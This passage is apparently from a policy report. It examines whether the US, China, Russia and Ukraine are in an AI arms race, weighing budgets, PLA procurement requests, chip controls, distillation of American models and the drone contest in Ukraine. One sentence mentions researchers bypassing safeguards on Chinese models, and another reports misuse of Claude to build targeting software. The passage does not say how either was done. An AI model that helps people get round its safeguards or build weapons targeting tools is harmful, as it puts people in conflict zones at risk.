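China is one of several reasons American officials give for the build-up, and it was the reason for Replicator. The Senate Appropriations Committee also justified its 2027 bill by pointing to "increasingly aligned adversaries", listing China first, then Russia, Iran and North Korea. Participants in a Senate hearing on DAWG's growth discussed the race between the United States, China and other countries to put AI into weapons, according to The Cipher Brief. Scharre accepted in 2021 that the United States and China arguably met two of Wallace's conditions, since they were roughly comparable in power and closely watched each other's defence policy.

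Pentagon officials, however, explained the drone money itself by pointing to Ukraine. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs force structure and resources for the Joint Staff, told DefenseScoop that the United States needed to learn from Ukraine's ability to fight "drone-on-drone" cheaply and on a large scale. He said drones and the defences against them now changed within weeks, while American weapons programmes usually took years. Benjamin Jensen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave Iran as another example, saying its $100,000 drones were destroying radars worth millions.

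Militaries normally copy weapons they have seen succeed abroad, whether or not they are in an arms race. Ukraine is a friendly country, and Iran is much too weak to be a comparable rival in Wallace's sense. Seeing these weapons succeed may still make the United States more worried about China, which could use them on a far larger scale. Some planned uses are unrelated to any major power. US Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America, intends to use DAWG's resources against what it calls narcoterrorism.

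The plan is also explicitly meant to sustain the defence industry over the long term, not only to equip the forces. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that purchases would be heavy in the early years and then fall to a level that kept production lines open. The largest part of the reconciliation request is $113.1 billion for the defence industrial base, slightly more than the $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomy, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The Pentagon promises "hundreds of thousands of jobs" in its budget slides. In opening remarks to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) in March, DAWG's director highlighted American drone-makers, citing designs from Oklahoma and California and components from New Hampshire and Florida.

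Wallace would have called these domestic forces, but they are hard to separate from the rivalry. A subsidy for a battery factory, for example, can be both a favour to a senator's home state and a precaution against war with China. Some of the industrial money is for minerals, batteries and chemicals that the United States now buys abroad, and the Pentagon wants to depend less on "adversarial sources".

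Domestic politics probably had more to do with the size of the total. Trump announced on 7 January 2026, almost three months before the administration published its request, that the budget should be $1.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion. He mentioned "very troubled and dangerous times" but named no rival. According to Cushman, in *Pentagon budget 2027*, Hurst said the increase was for the industrial base, the readiness of the forces and staying ahead of adversaries. The war with Iran had also used up large stocks of munitions. China is a good explanation of why the Pentagon has wanted large numbers of drones for the Pacific since 2023, but a much weaker explanation of why the request grew so suddenly in 2026.

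### How much of the budget is AI

Scharre argued against calling this competition an arms race because AI made up so little of defence spending. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the United States spent about $5 billion on AI-related military research and development in fiscal 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of a defence budget of more than $700 billion. Even if AI spending had doubled in a year, the whole budget would have grown by less than 1 percent. In October 2025 Scharre told the podcast host Rodriguez that AI still accounted for only about 1 percent of the defence budget. He called the rivalry between the United States and China an "adoption competition", in which the advantage would go to the military that learned to use the technology best.

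The same calculation for DAWG's request gives 54.6 divided by 1,500, or about 3.6 percent. (The $1,500 billion includes defence spending outside the Pentagon, mostly on nuclear weapons. The request is 3.8 percent of the department's own total of $1,450 billion.) The two figures aren't comparable, so they don't show that AI's share of the budget has grown fivefold since 2020. The first was an estimate of AI research in one year, while the second is a request for money for unmanned systems that may take five years to spend and that Congress may never approve.

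Much of the second figure is also for things other than AI, such as airframes, engines and warheads, and a person may steer the aircraft throughout its flight. Scharre told Rodriguez that most of the drones in Ukraine were remotely controlled. The Pentagon put DAWG's money under research and development because, as Whitney explained, the office would keep trying new designs instead of buying one model for years, but officials also intend to spend it on purchases, training and maintenance. DAWG's money would make up about 16 percent of the $343.7 billion that the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) gives for all military research, testing and development, although much of the office's work would not be research in the ordinary sense.

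The request includes a separate $58.5 billion for AI and the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Of this, $46 billion would pay for what the Pentagon calls a "sovereign AI arsenal", which consists mainly of computing infrastructure. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes plans for supercomputers and the facilities to run them. Another $6.8 billion would put AI into existing military and business systems, and $2.2 billion would go to advanced AI research.

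| What the figure covers | Amount | Share of the defence total |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related research and development, fiscal 2020 (estimate) | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| Advanced AI research, fiscal 2027 (request) | $2.2 billion | 0.15% |
| AI and command networks without the "AI arsenal" | $12.5 billion | 0.8% |
| DAWG | $54.6 billion | 3.6% |
| AI and command networks | $58.5 billion | 3.9% |
| DAWG, AI and command networks together | $113.1 billion | 7.5% |

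An analyst using accurate figures could therefore put AI's share of the 2027 request at less than 1 percent or more than 7 percent, depending on what counts as AI. The estimate in the last row is the most generous, since it counts every drone and command network as AI and assumes that the two lines do not overlap. No published figure isolates spending on the software that lets a weapon find or choose a target, which is the spending most relevant to autonomous weapons.

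AI and drone programs would account for at most a quarter of the proposed $445 billion increase in military spending. Drone and counter-drone systems would receive about $58 billion more than the Pentagon requested for them in 2026, or 13 percent of the increase. The AI arsenal would account for another 10 percent if all of its funding is new. The rest would go to other things, including missiles, ships, aircraft and the industrial base.

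Scharre's argument has a weakness, though, because a small share of the budget does not rule out an arms race in one kind of weapon. The same request includes $71.4 billion for nuclear forces, less than 5 percent of the total, yet few people would call nuclear competition unimportant. For both drones and nuclear weapons, the speed at which forces are growing, and whether a rival's forces are growing in response, are more informative than budget share. Scharre's calculation shows that AI was not driving American military spending in 2020, but it cannot show that there was no race in AI itself.

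### Commercial investment

Some estimates of spending in an AI race are much larger because they include what private companies spend on AI models, chips and data centres. Scharre rejected this approach in 2021, arguing that most of that money does not go into weapons, so including it would weaken the claim that the race was an arms race.

Wallace's test leads to the same conclusion, because a company that builds a data centre to sell services to businesses is competing with other companies, not with a foreign military. It would probably build the data centre even if relations between the United States and China were friendly. Counting that investment as arms spending would also count some money twice. When the Pentagon pays a company for access to an AI model, part of the fee covers the cost of developing the model, which is already included in the company's investment.

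It makes sense to count AI as military when an armed force buys it, pays for its development or uses it. The strongest argument for including commercial investment as well is that governments can turn it to military use. A country with many data centres and experienced AI engineers can adapt civilian technology faster than a country with few, and the 2027 request includes money to bring commercial AI into military systems. But this makes commercial AI a source of potential military power, as shipyards and steelworks were before 1914. Studies of the naval race between Britain and Germany count warships, not every merchant ship that the same yards could build.

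Some spending falls between the two. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital lends money to companies that make critical technologies, and the 2027 request includes $20 billion to support its loans. The loans are public money with a military purpose, but a factory built with one might sell most of its chips to civilian customers, so not all of its output would be military AI. A sensible count would include the government's subsidy and leave out the private investment that follows it. The $46 billion AI arsenal is more clearly military spending on AI, because the armed forces would own or control the computers, but it is not spending on weapons.

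### What the drones might change in war

The request shows what the Pentagon wants to buy, but not whether those purchases would make wars more destructive. Some of the money is for shooting down drones, which could save lives, and some is for carrying supplies. Jensen argued that robots could also save lives by holding dangerous positions in place of soldiers.

The software for controlling many machines at once is the part of DAWG's work most likely to increase destruction. Hurst said that the office was testing "orchestration tools for autonomy" with companies. Today a force that flies its drones by remote control needs enough trained pilots to fly them. If one person could direct hundreds of drones, the number of attacks would depend more on how many drones the force had. Scharre told Rodriguez that 10,000 drones working together would be very different from 10,000 each hunting alone,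 because they could attack from several directions and adjust to the enemy as a group. He expected such a change over the next several decades.

At the hearing that The Cipher Brief described, Senator Joni Ernst asked Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whether the Pentagon had formally reviewed Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in light of DAWG's growth. The department last updated the directive in 2023. An office that expands this quickly could field weapons faster than the department can test them.

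Scharre gives an earlier example of the danger in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft whose rotors tilt so it can take off like a helicopter, crashed four times during development and killed 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors. The same phenomenon later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests, so a programme can cut testing even when no rival is ahead. DAWG's five-year spending period could relieve some of the pressure to meet deadlines, but the plan to spend heavily in the early years would add to it.

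## China: the programme for intelligentized warfare

On 30 July 2026 Xi Jinping, the head of China's Communist Party, told senior party leaders that the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), should make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and "gradually establish an intelligent military system". The official account of the meeting, China Military's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), contains no budget, list of weapons or mention of a foreign rival.

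American officials cited China as the reason for Replicator, the drone programme that DAWG replaced. The two countries are in an arms race only if China is also arming abnormally fast, and doing so because of the United States. There is plenty of evidence about what the PLA wants from AI, much less about what it spends on it, and almost none about how well the resulting systems work.

### The doctrine

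Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation provides modern machinery, "informatization" connects forces through networks and data, and "intelligentization" adds AI. Intelligentized warfare uses AI throughout sensing, command and weapons. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that the PLA is working on the second and third stages at the same time.

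PLA doctrine holds that information decides modern wars, and two ideas follow from this. In "system destruction warfare", an army tries to paralyse its enemy by striking the sensors, communications and command posts that let the enemy's forces fight together, instead of wearing those forces down one ship or tank at a time. In "multi-domain precision warfare", AI helps find such weak points quickly and direct strikes on them. For example, if a group of warships relied on one satellite link for targeting data, software might detect this and recommend jamming the link instead of attacking the ships.

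The doctrine grew out of the earlier effort to build networks, which Chinese planners made a priority after watching American guided weapons defeat Iraq's army in 1991. In 2017 China's national AI plan called for AI to strongly support command and decision-making, war-gaming and simulation, defence equipment and other uses. Two years later, a Chinese defence white paper described intelligent warfare as approaching.

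In his July speech, Xi also called for tests under combat-like conditions and told the PLA to meet its goals for 2027, the hundredth anniversary of its founding. The word "gradually" suggests he did not think the intelligent system existed yet.

### What the PLA asks companies to build

The most detailed evidence comes from the PLA's public requests for proposals, in which military units describe what they want and invite companies to bid. Probasco and her co-authors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to pick these out of a larger set, then read many of them themselves.

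Many of the requests for sensing concerned the sea. Units wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar recordings, build three-dimensional images of small underwater objects, and combine data from several sensors to track ships. Other units wanted software to identify camouflaged soldiers or work out a satellite's orbit.

The PLA sought decision-support systems for every level of command. One would follow world events through news reports and other public data and predict how they might develop. Another would connect reconnaissance and supporting fire through a "collaborative tactical cloud", so that a unit that spotted a target could quickly pass the target's position to a unit able to hit it. In another request, the PLA sought the ability to control more than 80 unmanned aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

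Most of the targeting requests were for finding, locating and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing strike damage. The targeting requests are therefore better evidence of interest in decision-support systems than in autonomous weapons, although the study left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles for later work.

The PLA also wanted AI for propaganda and surveillance. One unit asked for a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of people). Other units wanted to detect deepfakes, recognise faces behind masks, or find out whether phone users had been gambling online.

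Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. Most of the requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. The study could not include classified documents. The requests show what units wanted, but not whether they received it, how many projects worked, or how many the PLA adopted.

The PLA advertises these needs so openly partly because it wants to reach companies outside the traditional arms industry. China's state defence conglomerates have struggled with AI, and the policy of military-civil fusion encourages the armed forces to draw on civilian technology. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 338 companies and institutions that won AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. Nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership. These firms, two-thirds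 of them founded after 2010, won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned enterprises or research institutions, although CSET still considers state enterprises the leaders in this market. It is unclear whether the PLA turned to these firms because of the fusion policy or because they had the technology it needed.

Language models from China have since become part of this trade. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe requests that name models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In August 2025 one unit requested a DeepSeek model to translate, answer questions and analyse flight paths. Another request was for a system that used DeepSeek to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

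### Estimates of AI spending

The best-known estimate of Chinese military AI spending dates from 2021, when CSET put it at more than $1.6 billion a year. CSET had gathered more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state defence companies published in 2020, and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among them. That is about half a percent of the records, and CSET described AI as a small fraction of the PLA's purchases.

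The Chinese estimate was about a third of Bloomberg Government's estimate of $5 billion for American military AI research and development in fiscal 2020. But the Chinese estimate covers systems and equipment instead, so comparing the two is a poor guide to which country was spending more.

Later studies have found many more documents. CSET's *How China Is Using AI To Win Future Wars* (2026) reports that CSET's fusion study drew on 2,857 contract awards. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by the commercial data company Datenna, used a simpler method, searching for the Chinese words for "smart" and "intelligence".

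| Study | What it counted | Period of the data |
|---|---|---|
| CSET (2021) | 343 AI equipment contracts among more than 66,000 records | 2020 |
| CSET, fusion study | 2,857 AI-related contract awards | 2023–24 |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 AI-related requests | 2023–24 |
| Datenna | 1,617 tenders matching keywords, from more than 850,000 records | Since 2020 |

The counts of 343 and 2,857 are not directly comparable, because the first study covered one year and counted equipment, while the second covered two years and used a wider definition that includes data collection and hardware that might run AI. The counts also give a contract for a robotic dog the same weight as one for a national command system. The studies show that the PLA buys AI widely, but none provides a reliable rate of growth, and no recent public figure replaces the $1.6 billion.

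### The wider military budget

China's total military spending grew steadily between 2016 and 2025, by an average of 5.5 percent a year on SIPRI's figures, which is below Wallace's threshold. In its latest annual report on China, the Pentagon calculated that the announced budget rose by 5.2 percent in real terms from 2023 to 2024 (Noury 2025, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*). The Pentagon also cites a "broad consensus" that the announced budget leaves out some military spending.

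The same Pentagon report calls China's build-up "historic", and both descriptions can be right. Spending that grows by 5.5 percent a year doubles in about thirteen years, so a country can change the balance of power without an abnormal increase in any one year. The Pentagon expects China to keep expanding two expensive forces that do not depend on AI. It forecasts nine aircraft carriers by 2035, six more than now, and further growth in the nuclear arsenal.

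The Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington defence consultancy, estimated that China's military spent $158 billion on equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (published on 4 December 2026). The difference is about 4 percent, so a modest overestimate of Chinese spending could account for it. An estimate for a single year also cannot show whether spending is accelerating.

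The $158 billion covers equipment of every kind, not only AI. AI would make up 1 percent of that total if the PLA still spent $1.6 billion a year on it, and 10 percent if its AI spending had grown tenfold since 2020. There is not enough public evidence to tell where in that range the true share lies, though the many small contracts make a share near 10 percent seem unlikely.

### American chips

The programme depends partly on American technology, because US companies design the most advanced AI chips. Since 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most powerful of these chips and has refused licences for China by default, as C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) explains. The Trump administration partly loosened this policy in December 2025, when it opened a way to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese buyers.

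PLA units have nevertheless asked for restricted chips. In May 2025 a military laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100s for research using DeepSeek and Alibaba models, according to McFaul and Bresnick. A July 2024 request for supercomputer time required the supplier to offer restricted Nvidia chips. McFaul and Bresnick have found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, but say they cannot judge how much of it the PLA uses.

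Sixteen H100s are enough to run the models that the laboratory named, but training a leading model takes thousands of chips. The restrictions therefore affect the PLA less through its own purchases than through the Chinese companies that build the models it uses. McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing those companies would slow the PLA too. But this can affect only future models. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so the PLA can keep using the existing ones.

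Enforcement is also incomplete. John Costello, a former White House cyber official now at the data firm WireScreen, found that the controls had caused delays and shortages but had not stopped military purchases. Buyers used shell companies and rented computing power, and some records listed servers containing American chips as Chinese products. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that enough chips have probably been smuggled to undermine the controls significantly.

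Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that the PLA doesn't need American chips and "simply can't rely" on them for security reasons. Huang has a commercial interest in selling to China, but many PLA requests specify Chinese technology, and Beijing has told its AI companies to use fewer foreign chips. CSET's earlier study *Silicon Twist* warned that tougher restrictions could harm American security and economic interests. On this evidence, limited access to chips makes the programme slower and more expensive but doesn't stop it.

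### American AI models

Chinese military researchers also learn from American AI models. In July 2026 Reuters reported on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents involving distillation, a way to transfer some of a large model's ability to a smaller one. Researchers put many questions to the large "teacher" model, collect its answers, and train a "student" model to imitate them. They may also collect the reasoning steps behind each answer. The student needs less computing power and no connection to the teacher, which makes it suitable for a drone or a classified network.

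*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a paper from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. The unit's researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. The resulting models wrote summaries almost as good as GPT-3.5's, according to *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026).

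AsiaOne also reports that China's National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that a drone could navigate and help choose targets after losing contact with its operator. The Academy of Military Sciences used it for target recognition in a simulated naval operation. AsiaOne does not say that either project used an American model. Distillation is a common technique, and the teacher models may have been Chinese.

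Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington who analysed over 60 of the papers, calls distillation from Western models important to Chinese AI but "not decisive". Most of the public-security research he found seemed to use Chinese teacher models. He also cites a study in which Chinese models identified themselves as Anthropic or OpenAI products after researchers bypassed their safeguards. This may indicate distillation, but a model could also learn such answers from chatbot text on the internet. The papers take one to two years to appear, so current work may be more advanced.

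The Chinese government rejects the American accusations. It accuses Washington of "hegemonism" in AI and says American companies do similar things. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, denied an American claim that it had used distillation to build its Kimi K3 model.

Some users in China have used American models for more direct military purposes. Anthropic, which does not sell access to its Claude models in China, reported such cases in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* describes a researcher who used Claude to develop about 16 software modules for attacking air defences. The software analysed radars, missile sites, command posts and communications, then ranked them as targets. At one point its default scenario contained 12 targets in Taiwan, including Patriot missile batteries, air bases and a command bunker. System destruction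 warfare gives priority to these kinds of targets. Anthropic itself identified the users, and the software may never have reached a military unit.

### Action and reaction

There is good evidence that each country responds to the other's technology. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA's requests concentrated on American strengths, especially submarines and satellites. In its 2019 defence white paper, China accused the United States of seeking absolute military superiority through new technology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a self-described defence intelligence writer in China used Claude to study American microwave weapons, including a vehicle-mounted weapon for stopping drone swarms that had become public only days earlier. The writer wanted to know how to counter that weapon and how it compared with Chinese systems, and was preparing briefings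 for restricted circulation.

China's pursuit of technological independence is also partly a response to American policy. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, states that Beijing wants to become impervious to what it sees as technological "containment". The chip restrictions give it more reason to want this.

American policymakers cite China more openly in their decisions. The rivalry motivated Replicator, the chip restrictions, and a package of bills to tighten those restrictions, which a House committee took up in April 2026. American analysts also cite China's experiments to argue for faster buying at home. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA's short deadlines should "further motivate" reform of Pentagon purchasing. Chinese planners could draw the same lesson from the American drone request, as Jervis's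 security dilemma would suggest. The decision to license H200 sales does not fit this pattern well, since a government in an all-out arms race would be unlikely to let its rival buy better chips.

Other parts of the Chinese programme have domestic causes. The PLA wants decision-support systems partly because it distrusts the judgement of its own officers, a problem it would have even if the United States had no AI programme. Some units asked for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet, and others for tools to monitor their own soldiers. The PLA uses private suppliers partly to make up for weaknesses in China's state arms companies. Taiwan is another motive, because China would need to find American ships and submarines in a war over the island, but China's claim to Taiwan is much older than military AI.

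Many of the two countries' technical choices are therefore plainly reactions to each other. But China's total spending is growing at close to a normal rate, and most of the American increase that would exceed Wallace's threshold has only been requested so far. The evidence fits a military technology competition better than an arms race in Wallace's sense, although a small, fast-growing AI programme could be hidden within those totals.

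The Chinese government presents its programme as defensive. In the July speech Xi said that a stronger military would safeguard China's "sovereignty, security and development interests". Two weeks earlier, at a conference in Shanghai, he had said that AI must always remain under human control. China Military's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he also urged countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far in AI or put one country's security above others'. He named no country, but the complaint matches China's objections to the American restrictions.

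The two speeches are compatible, because an army can use AI throughout its operations and still have people make the decisions. But Xi did not specify how much control a person must have over a weapon, a central dispute at the Geneva talks. Requests for software that tracks satellites seem to conflict with China's stated opposition to an arms race in space, though satellite operators also need such software to avoid collisions.

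### Reasons to doubt the threat

Chinese military writers provide some of the best arguments that Americans overstate the threat. A CSET review of dozens of Chinese journal articles found that defence experts warned of technical problems that could keep the PLA from making full use of AI. According to Recorded Future (2025), PLA researchers expect generative AI to improve intelligence work and help commanders make decisions, but also recognise its risks. Such writers may exaggerate the problems to win funding, as military writers in any country might, but they have less reason than American officials to make the PLA look strong.

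Public displays are weak evidence of ability. China has shown off autonomous drones, AI-powered naval weapons and "robot dogs", but experts told Euronews that the true extent of its military AI remains unclear (*'AI is the key to global power status'*, 2026). The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little recent combat experience to check its software against. In his July speech, Xi also called for more action against corruption and better supervision of major projects, which suggests that he does not fully trust the system responsible for delivering the new technology.

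Probasco and colleagues accept that China trails the United States in the most advanced AI models, but argue that this may not matter much if the PLA is better at using AI. Scharre's "adoption competition" rests on the same idea. This is a reason to watch what Chinese units do with AI in exercises, since neither the number of contracts nor the quality of China's best model would show how well the PLA uses it.

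### What it could change in a war

China has not used these systems in a major war, so there are no casualty figures or error rates by which to judge whether they make war more destructive. Faster targeting could let the PLA strike more places in the first hours of a war over Taiwan, but better sensors could help it hit its intended targets. The requests do not show which effect would be larger.

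Chinese leaders could misread American actions if they come to rely on software to interpret world events. For example, the software could classify an American ship movement meant as a warning as preparation for an attack. Probasco and colleagues therefore recommend that the two governments hold talks on decision-support systems, though they think a binding agreement is unlikely.

Submarine detection could matter even more. The United States keeps many of its nuclear weapons on submarines because an enemy cannot easily find and destroy them. The Chinese requests concern underwater detection in general and do not suggest that the PLA is close to tracking those submarines reliably. If it ever could, the United States would have to worry about losing part of its nuclear force in a surprise attack, and unarmed AI detection systems could then increase the danger of nuclear war more than a large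 fleet of armed drones.

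## Russia and Ukraine: drones, jamming and machine guidance

The war between Russia and Ukraine is the clearest current case of two states arming in response to each other. Since 2022, each side has kept introducing new drones and new ways to stop the other's. *The age of robotic warfare has arrived*, an opinion piece published by Arab News in August 2025, estimated that a new weapon usually gives an advantage for only two or three months.

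AI was a late addition to this contest, and its most common use is only to steer a drone over the last stretch to a target that a person has chosen. Cheap parts and mass production explain more of what drones have done in Ukraine than AI does, although machine guidance spread quickly in 2025 and 2026.

### Moves and countermoves

| Step | When | Who moved first | What it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
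| Cheap piloted drones in large numbers | 2022–23 | Ukraine | Russia's advantage in troops and heavy weapons |
| Large-scale jamming of radio links | By 2023 | Russia | Piloted drones |
| Cable-guided drones | 2024 | Russia | Jamming |
| Machine guidance for the last stretch | Development from 2023, wide use in 2025–26 | Neither clearly | Jamming |
| Interceptor drones | 2025 | Ukraine | Russia's long-range attack drones |

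The basic weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies into the target while watching video from its camera. Russia's army was not ready for such drones in 2022. Volunteers and private drone schools supplied and trained many of the army's first drone operators, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) (Bondar, 2026).

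An FPV drone normally depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam with noise. *The Drone Revolution* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, mostly to jamming. At that rate, a year's losses would equal 15 percent of the 800,000 drones Ukraine built in 2023. Jamming was still a serious problem more than a year later. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) recounts that Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team in late 2024 and early 2025, joined enthusiastically and left "a bit disillusioned".

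A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable has no radio link to jam. Russia was the first to use these drones at scale, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026). The cable is heavy, though, so the drone carries less explosive and cannot fly as long.

Machine guidance avoids jamming without the extra weight. The pilot picks out a target on the video and locks on to it. A small computer on the drone then keeps the target in view and steers towards it, even if the radio link fails. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, says both sides were growing more interested in such drones by mid-2023. In June 2025 it judged that neither was yet using AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. By July 2026 Trench Art was describing Ukraine's AI drones as suddenly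 everywhere, so Ukraine's use of them probably grew quickly over that year.

A second contest concerns the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that flies hundreds of kilometres and explodes on impact. Russia now builds its own versions under the name Geran. On 7 September 2025 it launched 805 Iranian-designed drones, its largest drone attack of the war up to then, according to The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025). When Ukraine used machine guns against Shaheds, Russia flew the drones above three kilometres, out of range. Ukraine then sent up interceptors, small drones that chase and destroy other drones. The interceptors succeeded 60 to 70 percent of the time on the best nights, according to allAfrica's *The Age of Robotic Warfare Has Arrived*. In late July 2025 Russia launched a jet-powered Shahed that could outrun most interceptors.

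By August 2026 Ukraine had developed faster interceptors with AI guidance, and by October its largest private delivery company was shooting down Shaheds. Russia has continued to send jet-powered drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia used roughly 60 to 65 of them against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours around the start of December. Because attack drones work better at night, the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin concluded that Russia was partly using the city to test and adjust AI guidance, though this is an inference about Russian intentions.

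Other parties' decisions also affect the contest. After Russia lost access to the Starlink satellite network early in 2026, it put more effort into mesh networks, in which drones pass signals to one another, which makes them harder to jam. Neither side keeps a technical lead for long. *Drones Robots and New Cost of War* (Bidochko, 2026) argues that calling this a technology race "misses the point", because neither side will win just by having more or better machines. Ukraine's strength is the short path from soldiers at the front to engineers and manufacturers, while Russia copies successful Ukrainian designs and produces them at scale. Russia also tests ideas from below. Its defence ministry set up a drone unit called Rubicon in August 2024, modelled partly on volunteer projects, and created a separate Unmanned Systems Forces branch in 2025.

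### Production

Ukraine publishes far more about its production than Russia does.

| Year | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 800,000 | – |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | 1.5 million |
| 2025 | At least 4 million | – |
| 2026 | 7 million planned | – |

The Ukrainian figures are from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026), which took the 2026 plan from a speech by Serhiy Boev, a deputy defence minister. *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026) gives similar defence ministry figures for 2025 and 2026. The best outside check is from OSW (2025), a Polish state research centre, which estimated 2024 output at about 2.2 million and expected more than 4.5 million in 2025. The Russian figure is from President Vladimir Putin, as reported by Reuters and cited in *Autonomous Systems Wage War*.

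All these totals mix small FPV drones with much larger aircraft, so they are a poor measure of firepower. Even the number of FPV drones is uncertain. OSW expected Ukraine to build just over 2 million of them in 2025. Denys Shmyhal, then the defence minister, said the armed forces would receive 3 million that year, almost two and a half times as many as in 2024 (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*). Imports could explain some of the difference, but Shmyhal said the overwhelming majority of Ukraine's drones were made in Ukraine.

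Claims about capacity are higher still. In July 2026 Zelensky said that Ukraine could build 10 million drones a year and planned to reach 20 million, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026*. The 10 million figure is what factories could make if someone paid for the orders, not expected output as the headline implies.

Money limits how many drones Ukraine can use. OSW reports that Ukraine's 2025 budget set aside about $18.5 billion for domestically made drones, more than the $16.5 billion the Pentagon requested for all its drones and counter-drone weapons in 2026. Even so, a Ukrainian brigade was using several hundred FPV drones a month when it needed about 2,500.

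### Casualties

Most published estimates attribute 70 to 80 percent of casualties to drones.

| Who makes the estimate | What it covers | Share due to drones |
|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko (2025), for the US Army War College | Battlefield casualties | 70–80% |
| Shekhovtsov, in *Russia’s War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing* | Casualties on both sides | 70–80% |
| Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary | One year's casualties in Ukraine | "Most" |
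| Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister | Russian targets destroyed or damaged in 2025 | About 80% |

These four figures are probably not independent measurements. The articles give the 70–80 percent range without explaining how it was calculated, and they may be repeating a common source. Casualties include the wounded as well as the dead, so the range doesn't give drones' share of deaths.

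Fedorov's figure has the clearest basis, but it includes equipment as well as people. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026) reports that the ministry counted 819,737 successful strikes in 2025, each confirmed on video, and more than 240,000 Russian soldiers killed or seriously injured. Video is better evidence than a pilot's word, but a count based on it may favour drones because, unlike artillery shells, they carry cameras. The ministry was also announcing plans to expand its drone forces at the time.

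### What the software adds

There is no public count of drones with machine guidance. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told The Strategist that more than 200 Ukrainian companies were developing AI-enabled drones and that more than 70 AI and computer vision systems were in use at the front. The number of systems does not show how many drones use them.

The Russian Molniya is better evidence that guidance is now common. Volunteers first built this fixed-wing drone from foam and plywood in garages, and the state then paid for mass production. Bondar reports that every mass-produced version now has basic machine guidance. After an operator chooses a target, the software follows it as a moving shape that stands out from the background, but cannot distinguish a tank from a bus.

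Low cost made the Molniya successful. The first version reportedly cost about $300, and one with better cameras and a satellite link costs about $5,000, compared with around $50,000 for the Lancet, a more sophisticated Russian attack drone. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. Even at $5,000 each, the Molniya-2s would have cost $11 million, against $20 million for the Lancets. The Russian military seems to favour this practical kind of AI. It rates its image-processing AI as close to ready or already in use, but its text-processing AI as experimental, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*.

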